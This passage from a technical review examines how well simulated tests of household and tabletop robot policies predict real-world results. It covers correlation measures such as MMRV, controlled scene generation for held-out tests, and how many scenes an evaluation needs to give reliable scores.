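The researchers started with an agent trained on the 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. They trained one copy further on those houses and another on variations of the target place. They then ran both on a low-cost wheeled robot in five places, with five target objects and three starting points in each.

| Real place | Trained on general ProcTHOR houses | Trained on variations of the place |
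|---|---|---|
| RoboTHOR test apartment | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Six-room apartment | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Three-room apartment | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Conference room | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Cafeteria | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| All five | 34.7% | 70.7% |

The first column is the most direct evidence here of how well training in generated houses carried over to real homes. In the two ordinary apartments, the general agent succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts. The agent that had practised in variations of those apartments succeeded in 20 of 30, although it had never seen their real colours, lighting or small objects. This suggests that much of the general agent's difficulty came from unfamiliar layouts, not only from the difference between simulated and real images.

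The researchers also had an exact digital copy of the RoboTHOR apartment, which had taken five days to produce. An agent that received its extra training only in this copy succeeded every time in simulation and 11 times out of 15 in the real apartment, the same as the Phone2Proc agent. But the agent trained in the copy failed when the researchers moved a target by 1.5 metres. When they moved the dining furniture, it stopped at a lamp that had originally stood beside the television it was looking for. It also failed with people walking about and with clutter on the floor. The Phone2Proc agent coped with every change.

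The researchers tested most of these changes in only a few attempts, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure it. They ran a full set of 15 attempts with different camera settings, in which the agent trained in the copy succeeded 4 times and the Phone2Proc agent 10 times.

A home changes from day to day, so testing an agent in a single exact copy could miss failures that occur after someone tidies up. Testing it in variations of the home could expose them. In Phone2Proc, however, Deitke and colleagues trained agents in the variations and tested them in the real rooms, so the experiment doesn't show whether scores in the variations would predict scores in the real rooms.

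### What it takes for a simulated score to predict a real one

Researchers check how well a simulated test predicts real performance by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the scores. The scores themselves can match, so that 60% in simulation means about 60% in reality. Sometimes only the ranking of the policies matches, which is enough for choosing between two policies but not for deciding whether either is ready for use.

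The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{S}$ the averages over all policies, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, rank correlation ignores how far apart two wrongly ordered policies really are. Researchers therefore often add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

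$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if two policies rank in opposite orders in simulation and in reality, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over the $N$ policies. A result of 0 means that the simulator has put no two policies in the wrong order.

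Suppose that policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real attempts, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator wrongly ranks C above B. The Pearson correlation is 0.91, the rank correlation is only 0.5, and the MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3 percentage points. The low MMRV is reassuring here because the real success rates of B and C are nearly equal. If the simulator had instead ranked A last and B ahead of C, the MMRV would be (25 + 20 + 25)/3 = 23.3 points.

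None of these measures shows whether simulated success rates match real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated copies of real scenes, three policies stacked dishes in 100%, 100% and 40% of real attempts, but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.88 and the MMRV is 0, yet someone who saw only the simulated scores would think that the first policy usually fails, though it never failed in the real attempts. Guessing would also put three policies in the right order one time in six.

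Researchers sometimes pool results from several tasks when they have few methods to compare. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs, because four methods per task are too few for stable rankings. But pooling can produce a high correlation just because some tasks are easier than others both in simulation and in reality. For example, policy A might succeed in 90% of real attempts at an easy task and 20% at a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 10%. If A scores 80% and 10% in simulation and B scores 90% and 20%, the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, but the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for individual tasks, which would reveal such a failure.

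### The correlation in MolmoSpaces

Kim and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between scores in MolmoSpaces and real scores. Both figures are for one task, in which a robot arm must grasp a named object and lift it at least a centimetre. The real scores come from 752 picking attempts in RoboArena, a benchmark that pools tests run by different groups on the same type of robot arm.

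Kim and colleagues don't give the number of policies in their text, but the rank correlation implies a minimum. With seven policies and no ties, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96. A correlation of 0.98 therefore needs at least eight policies, unless some tied or the points include more than one score per policy. A correlation over about eight policies is respectable by the field's standards, though one outlier could still change it noticeably.

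The figures concern generated scenes: the standard picking test uses houses produced by ProcTHOR's placement rules, with extra objects from Objaverse. MolmoSpaces also includes a careful replica of one real kitchen, but as a separate set. The robot therefore faced different tables and objects in simulation than in reality. This makes the result more impressive than a match between a room and its replica, and more relevant to whether generated houses can stand in for real places.

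Kim and colleagues also found positive correlations for opening and closing doors and drawers, but with wider error bars because there were fewer real attempts. Their standard versions of those tasks use the hand-made AI2-THOR rooms, so the evidence about generated houses is limited to picking.

The correlation doesn't show that simulated and real scores are at the same level. The real scores include partial credit, while the simulated ones count only complete successes. The correlation also doesn't guarantee that policies of similar quality will be ranked correctly. In MolmoSpaces, π0.5 usually beat the older π0 by 14 percentage points at picking, but the gap shrank to less than 1 point when Kim and colleagues worded the requests with verbs that were common in the policies' training data.

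### Copies of real scenes and learned simulators

Unlike MolmoSpaces, *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copies real scenes. A person films a scene for two to five minutes, and software rebuilds it from thousands of small coloured discs that together look like a photograph from any angle. The software also extracts a solid surface so that objects can rest on the table, and the user adds movable objects that a 3D generator has made from photographs. The reconstruction takes a computer about half an hour, whereas the RoboTHOR copy took five days, but a PolaRiS scene covers only the robot's surroundings and not a whole apartment.

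Jain and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores, and 0.98 with the policies' scores in RoboArena. They found that agreement improved significantly if they first gave each policy a little extra training on simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations came from other scenes and could involve other tasks, so the policies weren't trained on the test itself. But this extra training, which Kim and colleagues did not need, means that the policy in the simulator differs slightly from the one on the real robot, and that anyone who wants to test a new policy has to be able to retrain it.

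Results may also be less favourable when other researchers choose the tasks. *SimFoundry* also tested its policies in PolaRiS and found that most did poorly, particularly on tasks for which they had received extra training on a real robot.

*WorldComposer* (2026) generates "digital cousins", scenes that resemble a real one without matching it exactly. This is somewhat like Phone2Proc's approach, but *WorldComposer* uses the scenes for testing. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.91 across three tasks, four policies and several degrees of change. The simulated rates were also close to the real ones, so here the two agreed in level as well as in order. However, the correlation pools tasks and degrees of change, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty.

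Other researchers replace the simulator with a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see next. Jain and colleagues found in 2025 that openly available networks of this kind modelled physical contact poorly. Later results have been better. *RoboWorld* (2026) starts from the opening situations of real RoboArena tests and lets each policy act in generated video. Its scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Google's researchers used the same general method in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) and ranked eight versions of one policy accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

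| Study | Simulated scenes | Basis of the comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Generated houses | Picking, 752 real attempts in RoboArena | 0.96 |
| Jain and colleagues | Copies of real scenes | Average over their own real tests | 0.9 |
| Jain and colleagues | Copies of real scenes | Scores in RoboArena | 0.98 |
| *WorldComposer* | Variants of real scenes | Three tasks, four policies, pooled | 0.91 |
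| *SimFoundry* | Copies of real scenes | Stacking dishes, three policies | 0.88 |
| *RoboWorld* | Generated video from real starting images | RoboArena leaderboard, eight policies | 0.989 |

The table doesn't show which kind of scene best predicts real results, because the studies used different policies and tasks. Policies that range from nearly useless to very good are also easier to rank than policies of similar quality, so a high correlation can reflect the choice of policies as much as the scenes. The table does suggest that a simulated test can rank policies for picking up objects well without copying a particular real tabletop.

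Some evidence is much more limited. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes, compared simulated and real results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. The researchers explain that physically recreating more of their scenes would be very difficult, and that they built the simulator to avoid such work.

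All of these comparisons concern robot arms, and RoboArena's tests are not a sample of homes. Kadian and colleagues compared nine navigation models in one laboratory and a scanned replica of it, not in generated houses. MolmoSpaces includes a navigation test with 2,000 episodes in 679 generated houses, but Kim and colleagues did not compare its scores with results from real-world tests. They have shown that generated houses can rank policies for picking up a mug, but the experiments with scans give reason to doubt that such houses would correctly rank agents on how well they find a mug.

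## How controlled sampling creates held-out tests

When a robot can't find a mug in a new house, the cause may be the house's size, dim light or the mug's unfamiliar shape. A tester can separate these causes only by controlling how the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Some scene generators make this easy, while others allow almost no control.

### Generators controlled only by a seed

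The simplest generators take a seed and return a scene, as Procgen's do. The tester can't ask for a larger maze or a darker background, and the order of the seeds means nothing, so level 501 may look nothing like level 500. Kirk and colleagues point out that the only meaningful choice left is how many seeds the agent trains on. That allows three kinds of split:

- One training scene: the agent trains on a single seed, and the test scenes come from everything the generator can produce.
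- A small training set: the agent trains on perhaps 200 seeds, and the test scenes again come from the full range.
- Everything except held-out seeds: the agent trains on any seed apart from some that the tester reserves for the test.

Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that trains agents on one scene, probably because the problem is too hard. A robot that has seen only one kitchen can't tell which of its features all kitchens share. A small training set is more useful because it has enough variety for an agent to learn something general but is small enough to memorise. When agents memorise it, as many did in Procgen, a large generalisation gap reveals this.

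Holding out only some seeds is a much weaker test. Suppose a generator accepts a million seeds and the tester reserves 1,000. The agent trains on scenes from the other 999,000, which are far too many to memorise, and every common kind of scene in the test also occurs in training. Its training and test scores will be nearly equal even if it relies on patterns in how the generator builds scenes. Kirk and colleagues think this split mostly measures how well a training algorithm optimises, and that it tests generalisation only by ruling out memorisation. They still want it to become standard in reinforcement learning, because researchers have often tested agents in the same environment where they trained.

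### Why seeds alone can't explain a failure

If an agent succeeds in 60% of new levels, a researcher can't tell from that figure whether it fails mainly in large levels, dark ones or those with moving enemies. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on seeds alone. With such a benchmark, a researcher who wants to improve agents' performance in large mazes can't isolate that problem or tell whether a new training method has helped with it.

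The tester could generate 10,000 levels, measure each one and sort them by size. Kirk and colleagues consider this possible but laborious. It works best for things a program can count, such as rooms. However, rare combinations will still be rare among the generated levels, and sorting can't produce two levels that are identical except for their lighting.

Their remedy is to generate part of the scene at random and let the tester set the important factors directly. They give MiniHack and Obstacle Tower as examples.

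MiniHack builds levels from NetHack, an old dungeon game with a language for describing its maps. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) shows a level file that fixes the walls and puts a bat on a particular square. The file has the game scatter five random food items and some traps, and add gold with a probability of 10%. A tester could replace the bat with any of more than 580 other kinds of monster without changing the rest of the file.

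Samvelyan and colleagues used this control to make a simple task harder in stages. An agent had to cross a row of rooms, and the researchers made this harder by adding monsters, adding locked doors or replacing the walls with lava. With four rooms, agents made progress in the plain version and the version with monsters, but not in those with locked doors or lava. With all three changes combined, agents learned nothing even with two rooms. Each agent played the same version it had trained on, so the experiment shows what makes the task hard to learn, but not which changes agents fail to generalise to.

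Obstacle Tower tests generalisation in a 3D game where an agent climbs through floors of rooms with puzzles, enemies and locked doors. The seed determines the floor plans and the contents of the rooms, while the tester can choose the visual theme, which sets the textures and the shapes of objects. In *Obstacle Tower*, Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on either one tower or 100, using two themes, Ancient and Moorish. They tested the agents on a fixed tower, on five new towers, and on new towers with an unfamiliar Industrial theme. Fifteen people also played, after five minutes of practice. The table gives the average number of floors solved, out of 25. Rainbow is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored experience.

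| Player | Fixed tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Rainbow agent trained on 100 towers solved 3.4 floors in towers with new seeds, compared with 4.8 in the fixed tower, so a test with new seeds alone would have suggested that it generalised fairly well. When the theme changed too, it solved 0.8 floors, so it depended heavily on how its training towers looked. People also solved fewer floors with the new theme, which suggests that the Industrial towers were harder for everyone, but their score fell by 40%, compared with 76% for the agent.

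Floor number helped locate another weakness. The agents trained on 100 towers got stuck around floor 5, where locked doors first appear. Juliani and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't remember which doors they had already found locked, because they had no long-term memory.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

A tester who can set factors directly can make held-out scenes differ from the training scenes in several ways. Suppose a household robot trains in houses of 1 to 6 rooms by day, but only 1 to 3 rooms by night. ProcTHOR could generate these houses, since it can vary both the number of rooms and the time of day.

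A new two-room house at night tests interpolation, because the robot has trained in other two-room houses at night. A five-room house at night tests a new combination of familiar values, because the robot has trained in five-room houses and at night, but never in a five-room house at night. A nine-room house by day tests extrapolation, because nine rooms is outside the range of sizes it trained on.

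The table adds two more daytime tests for comparison and a second robot that trained on 1 to 10 rooms both by day and at night. All the success rates are invented.

| New test houses | Relation to the first robot's training | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, day | Interpolation | 86% | 85% |
| 2 rooms, night | Interpolation | 82% | 83% |
| 5 rooms, day | Interpolation | 75% | 75% |
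| 5 rooms, night | New combination | 49% | 70% |
| 9 rooms, day | Extrapolation | 52% | 66% |

The first robot's average success rate over the five rows is about 69%, but this hides most of the useful detail. In two-room houses, its success rate is 4 points lower at night than by day (86 − 82). By day, it is 11 points lower in five-room houses than in two-room houses (86 − 75). If the two effects simply added up, the robot would succeed in 86 − 4 − 11 = 71% of five-room houses at night. It actually succeeds in 49%, so darkness and size together reduce its success by more than the sum of their separate effects.

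The second robot succeeds in 70% of large houses at night, 21 percentage points more than the first. Since the two robots do about equally well in the familiar conditions, the difference is probably due to the first robot's lack of practice in large houses at night, rather than to those houses being unusually hard for any robot.

In nine-room houses, the first robot scores 23 points lower than in five-room houses by day. The second robot, which has practised in large houses, loses 9 points. So about 9 of the first robot's 23 lost points come from longer searches, and the other 14 from the limits of its training. Without the second robot, a tester might attribute the whole drop to poor extrapolation.

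The training range also affects how hard a new combination is. If the first robot had trained at night only in one-room houses, it would have had no evidence about how darkness affects a search through several rooms. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent trains while either friction or gravity varies and the other stays fixed. The agent never sees both change together, so new combinations become much harder. A tester can also leave a gap inside the range, for example by training on 1 to 3 and 5 to 6 rooms and testing on 4.

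Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation between ordered values, such as numbers of rooms, to be easiest. New combinations of unordered values, such as types of lighting, should be harder, and extrapolation along an ordered scale harder still. They expect an entirely new, unordered value to be hardest, for example when a robot trained only in daylight and lamplight enters a room full of smoke. They see no reason for standard reinforcement learning to handle such values correctly, so an agent would need another source of knowledge, such as training in related environments.

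A policy can still fail completely on new combinations. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on picking up a named object from a table holding five. The table had five regions, and each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two during the test. The policy had therefore seen every object and every region, but not the pairings used in the test.

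SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of attempts with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. Emukpere and colleagues also found that the gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the correct object in every attempt with familiar pairings, but in only 2% with new ones. A policy that picked one of the five regions at random would have got close about 20% of the time, so SmolVLA was probably going to places where the object had stood in training. The arm still grasped some object in 31% of attempts with new pairings, down from 57% with familiar ones, which shows that it had kept part of its grasping skill but used it on the wrong objects.

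### Holding out objects, layouts and kinds of place

A tester can also keep whole parts of the scenes out of training. Each choice tests a different ability.

| Held out of training | Still familiar | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Object models | Categories and kinds of room | Recognise a known kind of object in a new shape |
| Whole categories | Kinds of room and basic actions | Find or handle a kind of object it has not practised with |
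| Layouts | Object models and categories | Search or reach without a learned route |
| Scene types | Some objects and basic actions | Cope with new contents and arrangements together |

For object models, the tester divides the asset library before generating any scenes. Kim and colleagues assigned 80% of their 129,000 Objaverse models to training, 10% to validation and 10%, or about 12,900 models, to testing. They had already removed categories with only one model, since a single model can't appear in more than one set.

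Holding out categories requires more judgement. A robot that has practised with teacups may handle mugs easily, even if "mug" never appeared in its training tasks. Vision-language-action models also learn from large collections of images and text before any robot training, so a tester who removes mugs from the robot's demonstrations can show that it handles mugs without having practised with them, but not that the model has never encountered one.

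New seeds usually give new layouts, but the same floor-plan patterns may recur. A stricter test would hold out some of the patterns. For instance, ProcTHOR's published houses come from 16 room specifications, so a tester could train agents on houses from 12 of them and test on houses from the other four. The tester could also hold out a scene type, by training an agent in homes and testing it in museums. That test is demanding, but a failure is hard to explain because the objects, room sizes and arrangements all change at once.

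Several recent benchmarks for robot arms combine these choices. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) introduced a simulated test in which an arm puts objects into containers. Its four suites use familiar objects, new objects, new containers, and new objects in a new environment. Layouts, camera views and instructions vary at random in all four, so a policy can't pass even the suite with familiar objects by replaying a movement. *APT* (2026) reused the suites.

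Comparing the suites shows part of why a policy fails. If it does well with new objects but badly with new objects in a new environment, the environment is probably the problem. But no suite puts familiar objects in a new environment, so a tester can't tell whether the environment would cause trouble on its own or only when the objects are also new.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) divides its tests more finely. Each of its 16 altered LIBERO tasks changes one thing: four change the destination, four change the object to pick up, four use an object that no training task involved handling, and four move the task to a different scene. The benchmark also includes ten unaltered training tasks, because a method that improves results on the altered tasks might make the policy worse at tasks it could already do. For each of the 26 tasks, every method starts from the same 50 arrangements,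 which makes 1,300 attempts per method.

### Changing one factor while the rest stays the same

The clearest way to find a cause is to run an agent twice in scenes that differ in only one respect. For example, a robot starts at the same point in the same house and looks for the same mug, first by day and then by night. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 such pairs by day and 60 by night, darkness lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points. Differences between houses can't explain the drop, because both runs in each pair took place in the same house.

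Changing one factor while keeping the rest of a scene fixed requires care in writing the generator. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If switching a house from day to night uses one extra number, every later choice gets a different number, and the furniture changes too. Programmers can prevent this by giving each factor its own seed, or by generating the house once and editing only the lighting.

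A scan rarely allows such a test because its furniture is fixed in the mesh and its lighting is part of the photographs on its surfaces. A tester can brighten the whole image but can't move the shadows. The tester can still change the robot's setup, such as its starting point or camera height. Much more can be changed in homes rebuilt from separate 3D models, like those in HSSD-200.

*Evo-DexBench* (2026) applies the method to robot hands performing tasks such as closing a laptop or opening a pair of scissors. Each task has 100 episodes, 20 in the standard scene and 20 for each of four kinds of change. The changes include camera position, lighting, and object placement. All policies in a comparison get the same seeds and layouts, so one policy can't do better just by drawing easier scenes.

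The size of each change matters as much as its kind. *Evo-DexBench* varies the ambient light between 70% and 130% of its normal strength and turns one of its cameras sideways by up to 7.5 degrees. LIBERO-Plus swings its camera round by up to 75 degrees. A policy could pass the camera test in one benchmark and fail it in the other, so a claim that a policy is robust to camera changes means little without the range.

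Emukpere and colleagues varied the size of the region in which each object could start, from 4 by 6 centimetres, through two intermediate sizes, to an entire surface of 35 by 50 centimetres. SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of attempts with the smallest regions, between 37% and 48% with the two intermediate sizes, and 2% when objects could start anywhere on the surface. The smallest regions are about the size of LIBERO's, so testing only with those would have made the policy look excellent.

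The researchers retrained SmolVLA for each setting, so unfamiliar positions at test time don't explain the low scores. The policy failed to learn the harder version of the task even when trained on it. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference to SmolVLA's performance in the hardest setting.

### MolmoSpaces-Bench

Kim and colleagues used many of these methods in MolmoSpaces-Bench, which they released in February 2026 with their collection of scenes. It has eight tasks:

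- going to a named object
- picking up an object
- placing an object in or on another
- placing an object in or on the one of several similar containers that has a given colour
- placing an object next to another
- opening a drawer, cupboard or appliance
- closing one
- opening a door

Each task has 2,000 samples. Each sample specifies the scene, robot, cameras and instruction, so the benchmark is a fixed set of episodes. Its designers balanced the set across scenes, object categories and individual models, and checked that the robot could physically complete every episode.

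The results show why the balance of objects matters. π0.5 tends to grasp from above and did better on mugs and bowls. CAP, a family of policies that each learn a single task, tends to grasp from the side and did better on bottles and apples. A test made up mostly of mugs would therefore favour π0.5, and one mostly of bottles would favour CAP.

Balancing also leaves few episodes for each category and house. The navigation test has 2,000 episodes, which send the robot to objects from 568 categories in 679 houses. That is an average of about three episodes per house and 3.5 per category, which is too few to show reliably whether an agent has trouble with a particular category, such as kettles.

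Kim and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Most of the π models' training data for this type of arm came from DROID, a collection of demonstrations on real robots, so the researchers measured how the models performed as conditions moved away from those in DROID.

| Factor | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Verbs that are more common in DROID's instructions | π0's deficit against π0.5 shrank from 14 points to within 1 |
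| Starting pose | Joints moved away from DROID's usual position | π0.5's success declined |
| Lighting | Brighter or dimmer light | Little effect |
| Wrist camera | View blocked | π0.5's success fell to 2% |
| Third-person camera | View blocked | π0.5's success fell to 20% |

Kim and colleagues infer from the wording result that the weakness of π0, the older model, lies in how it processes language, since it could evidently perform the movements when the request was familiar. The inference depends on the assumption that the two models trained on similar robot data, and they tested it only for picking.

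Kim and colleagues suggest that lighting probably mattered so little because developers often alter the colours and brightness of training images. But they changed only the light's intensity, so the result doesn't cover hard shadows or coloured lamps.

Blocking a camera tests a different kind of robustness, because it takes information away from the policy instead of giving it an unfamiliar scene. The results show that π0.5 depends mainly on its wrist camera's close-up view. Tests for its weaknesses should therefore focus on anything that degrades that view, such as a large object in the gripper.

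### Factors that depend on one another

Some factors can't vary independently. ProcTHOR builds larger houses when there are more rooms. Before it cuts the corners and enlarges the plan, a two-room house has sides of 3 to 5 metres and a nine-room house has sides of 8 to 10, so the largest two-room plan covers 25 square metres and the smallest nine-room plan covers 64. An agent that fails in nine-room houses may fail because of the number of rooms or because it runs out of time on the longer walk.

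A tester could change the generator to produce homes with two very large rooms or nine small ones, which would partly separate the number of rooms from the total floor area. But some combinations are impossible, such as nine usable rooms in 25 square metres, and others would be so unlike real homes that the results would hardly matter.

Feasibility checks can also link factors that were sampled independently. *One Hand Watches The Other* (2026) builds on RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks. RLBench samples object positions over a wide area, tests whether the arm can do the task, and samples again if it can't. This gives far more variety than keeping every object in a small safe zone. However, if the arm can handle light, narrow objects near the edge of its reach but not bulky ones, the accepted scenes will have bulky objects mostly near the middle. The tester should look at the factors in the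 accepted scenes as well as the ranges in the generator's settings.

### Too many combinations to test

The number of combinations, or cells, is found by multiplying together the number of values each factor can take. Five factors with four values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells. Changing one factor at a time from a standard scene needs only $1 + 5 \times 3 = 16$ cells, which is why so many benchmarks do it.

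Changing one factor at a time requires fewer cells, but it doesn't show what happens when factors combine. In LIBERO-Plus, pairs of changes reduced performance more than expected from their separate effects. A compromise is to test each change alone and every pair of changes. There are ten pairs of factors, and each has $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations of changed values, which makes 90 cells. Adding the 15 single changes and the unchanged scene gives $1 + 15 + 90 = 106$ cells.

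Even three factors produce many combinations to test on a real robot. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied an object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That makes 11 × 11 × 3 × 3 = 1,089 possible combinations, several hundred of which were usable for each task. The researchers ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks, then used the results to find out how many trials a more efficient method could have saved.

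Their method chooses each trial in the light of the earlier ones. It starts with a few random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in every untested combination, along with how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial goes where it should reduce the uncertainty most. One version judges how alike two combinations $x$ and $x'$ are by this formula:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

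Here $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and $\sigma^2$ sets how much scores vary overall. The model learns a length $\ell_i$ for each factor from the trials. If $\ell_i$ is large, even a big change in that factor has little effect on the predicted score, so the lengths also indicate which factors matter.

With a limit of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random selection. It relies on similar conditions giving similar results, which seems reasonable for neighbouring positions on a table. It could still miss a policy's failure at one isolated spot, perhaps caused by a reflection.

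### Variation that nobody included

Sampling by factor covers only the factors that someone listed. A test built with ProcTHOR's one-storey houses, for example, would not show whether a robot can cope with stairs.

Lai and colleagues describe a coverage check, in which designers compare a benchmark with the full range of abilities it should test, not just the cases that were easiest to generate. They also advise revising the tasks when trials expose a fault in the benchmark. Both steps help, but a designer who has never thought of stairs may also overlook them in the check. Scans of real homes are a better safeguard because nobody has to list what they contain.

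### Scenes chosen because agents fail in them

Some programs search for difficult scenes instead of sampling them at random. Samvelyan and colleagues tried one such method, called PAIRED, in MiniHack. An adversary places walls, lava, a monster and a locked door in a small room. Two agents then attempt the level, and the adversary's reward is the difference between their scores:

$$\text{regret} = \text{return of the second agent} - \text{return of the agent in training}$$

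The adversary gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents would fail it. It does best with levels that the second agent can solve but the agent in training can't. After training this way only in 5-by-5 rooms, the agent did better in larger levels with several rooms, monsters and lava.

Scenes found by searching for difficult cases are good for discovering weaknesses but bad for estimating how often an agent will fail. Suppose that 90% of homes are ordinary and a robot succeeds in 95% of them, while the other 10% are difficult and it succeeds in 30%. Its average success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If a search fills half the test with difficult homes, the same robot scores 62.5%.

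When the tester knows how common each kind of scene is, a weighted average corrects the figure:

$$\text{average success} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the success rate in scenes of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of such scenes in the places where the robot will work. Balanced benchmarks need the same correction, since real homes don't contain equal numbers of every object.

Weighting fails if the tester also picked the hardest scenes within each kind, because $s_k$ is then too low. LIBERO-Plus has this problem because it removed tasks that all or most of its baseline models could solve. Such selection can also distort a ranking. If a tester collects scenes in which policy A fails and then runs policy B in them, B will probably look better than A, even if both fail equally often in scenes that weren't selected this way.

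## How many scenes a reliable test needs, and how to keep it fair

Suppose a tester has time for 1,000 episodes. They could run 100 in each of 10 kitchens, or one in each of 1,000 kitchens. The second plan gives a much more precise estimate of how the robot will do in new kitchens, because kitchens differ in difficulty. If the ten happen to be small and tidy, the robot's score will be too high, and running more episodes in them can't correct this.

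### The variance of a score

If the tester draws $K$ scenes at random and runs $J$ episodes in each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{KJ}$$

The between-scene variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from scene to scene. The within-scene variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much results differ between episodes in the same scene. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this form for tests of physical robots. It points out that extra episodes reduce only the within-scene part, so they cannot bring the variance below $\sigma_b^2 / K$.

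Suppose the robot succeeds in 50% of episodes on average, and its success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenes. The between-scene variance is 0.2² = 0.04. A single pass-or-fail result has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 within scenes. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

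| Plan | Between-scene part | Within-scene part | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenes, 100 episodes each | 0.04 / 10 = 0.004 | 0.21 / 1,000 = 0.00021 | 6.5 points | ±13 points |
| 1,000 scenes, 1 episode each | 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.00004 | 0.21 / 1,000 = 0.00021 | 1.6 points | ±3 points |

A tester who treated all 1,000 episodes as independent would report ±3 points for both plans. Similar mistakes occur in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for a reading test called DROP when allowing for these groups, and 0.44 points when wrongly treating the questions as independent.

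The correction is less reliable when there are few groups. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which factory robots do one job after another without a reset, warns of this problem in tests with few runs. In the ten-kitchen example, the tester would also have to estimate the between-scene spread from only ten success rates, which widens the interval from ±13 to about ±15 points.

The formula doesn't apply if the tester cares only about the fixed scenes. If a company will use the robot only in those ten kitchens, uncertainty about other kitchens doesn't matter, so the between-scene part drops out and 1,000 episodes give an interval of about ±3 points. The formula also assumes that the tester drew the scenes at random. If a designer picked ten attractive kitchens, the score may be wrong by an amount that no formula can calculate.

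The number of episodes per scene should depend on how long scenes take to build. With the same assumptions, an interval of ±5 points requires 385 scenes with one episode each, or 94 scenes with ten episodes each. A generator can produce 385 scenes in minutes, so one episode in each is the better plan. If every scene takes days to build, building 94 scenes and running 940 episodes may take less time overall. With fewer than 62 scenes, the interval stays wider than ±5 points no matter how many episodes are run.

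### How precise existing tests are

The table applies the same assumptions to real sets of test scenes. The number of episodes in ArchitecTHOR's five test houses is also an assumption. The other designs come from Khanna and colleagues, except for the MolmoSpaces navigation test.

| Scenes | Number | Episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchitecTHOR test houses | 5 | 1,000 (assumed) | ±18 points |
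| Matterport3D validation buildings | 10 | 658 | ±13 points |
| HM3D validation buildings | 36 | 1,080 (30 each) | ±7 points |
| MolmoSpaces navigation test | 679 | 2,000 | ±2.5 points |
| ProcTHOR validation houses | 1,000 | 10,000 (10 each) | ±1.5 points |

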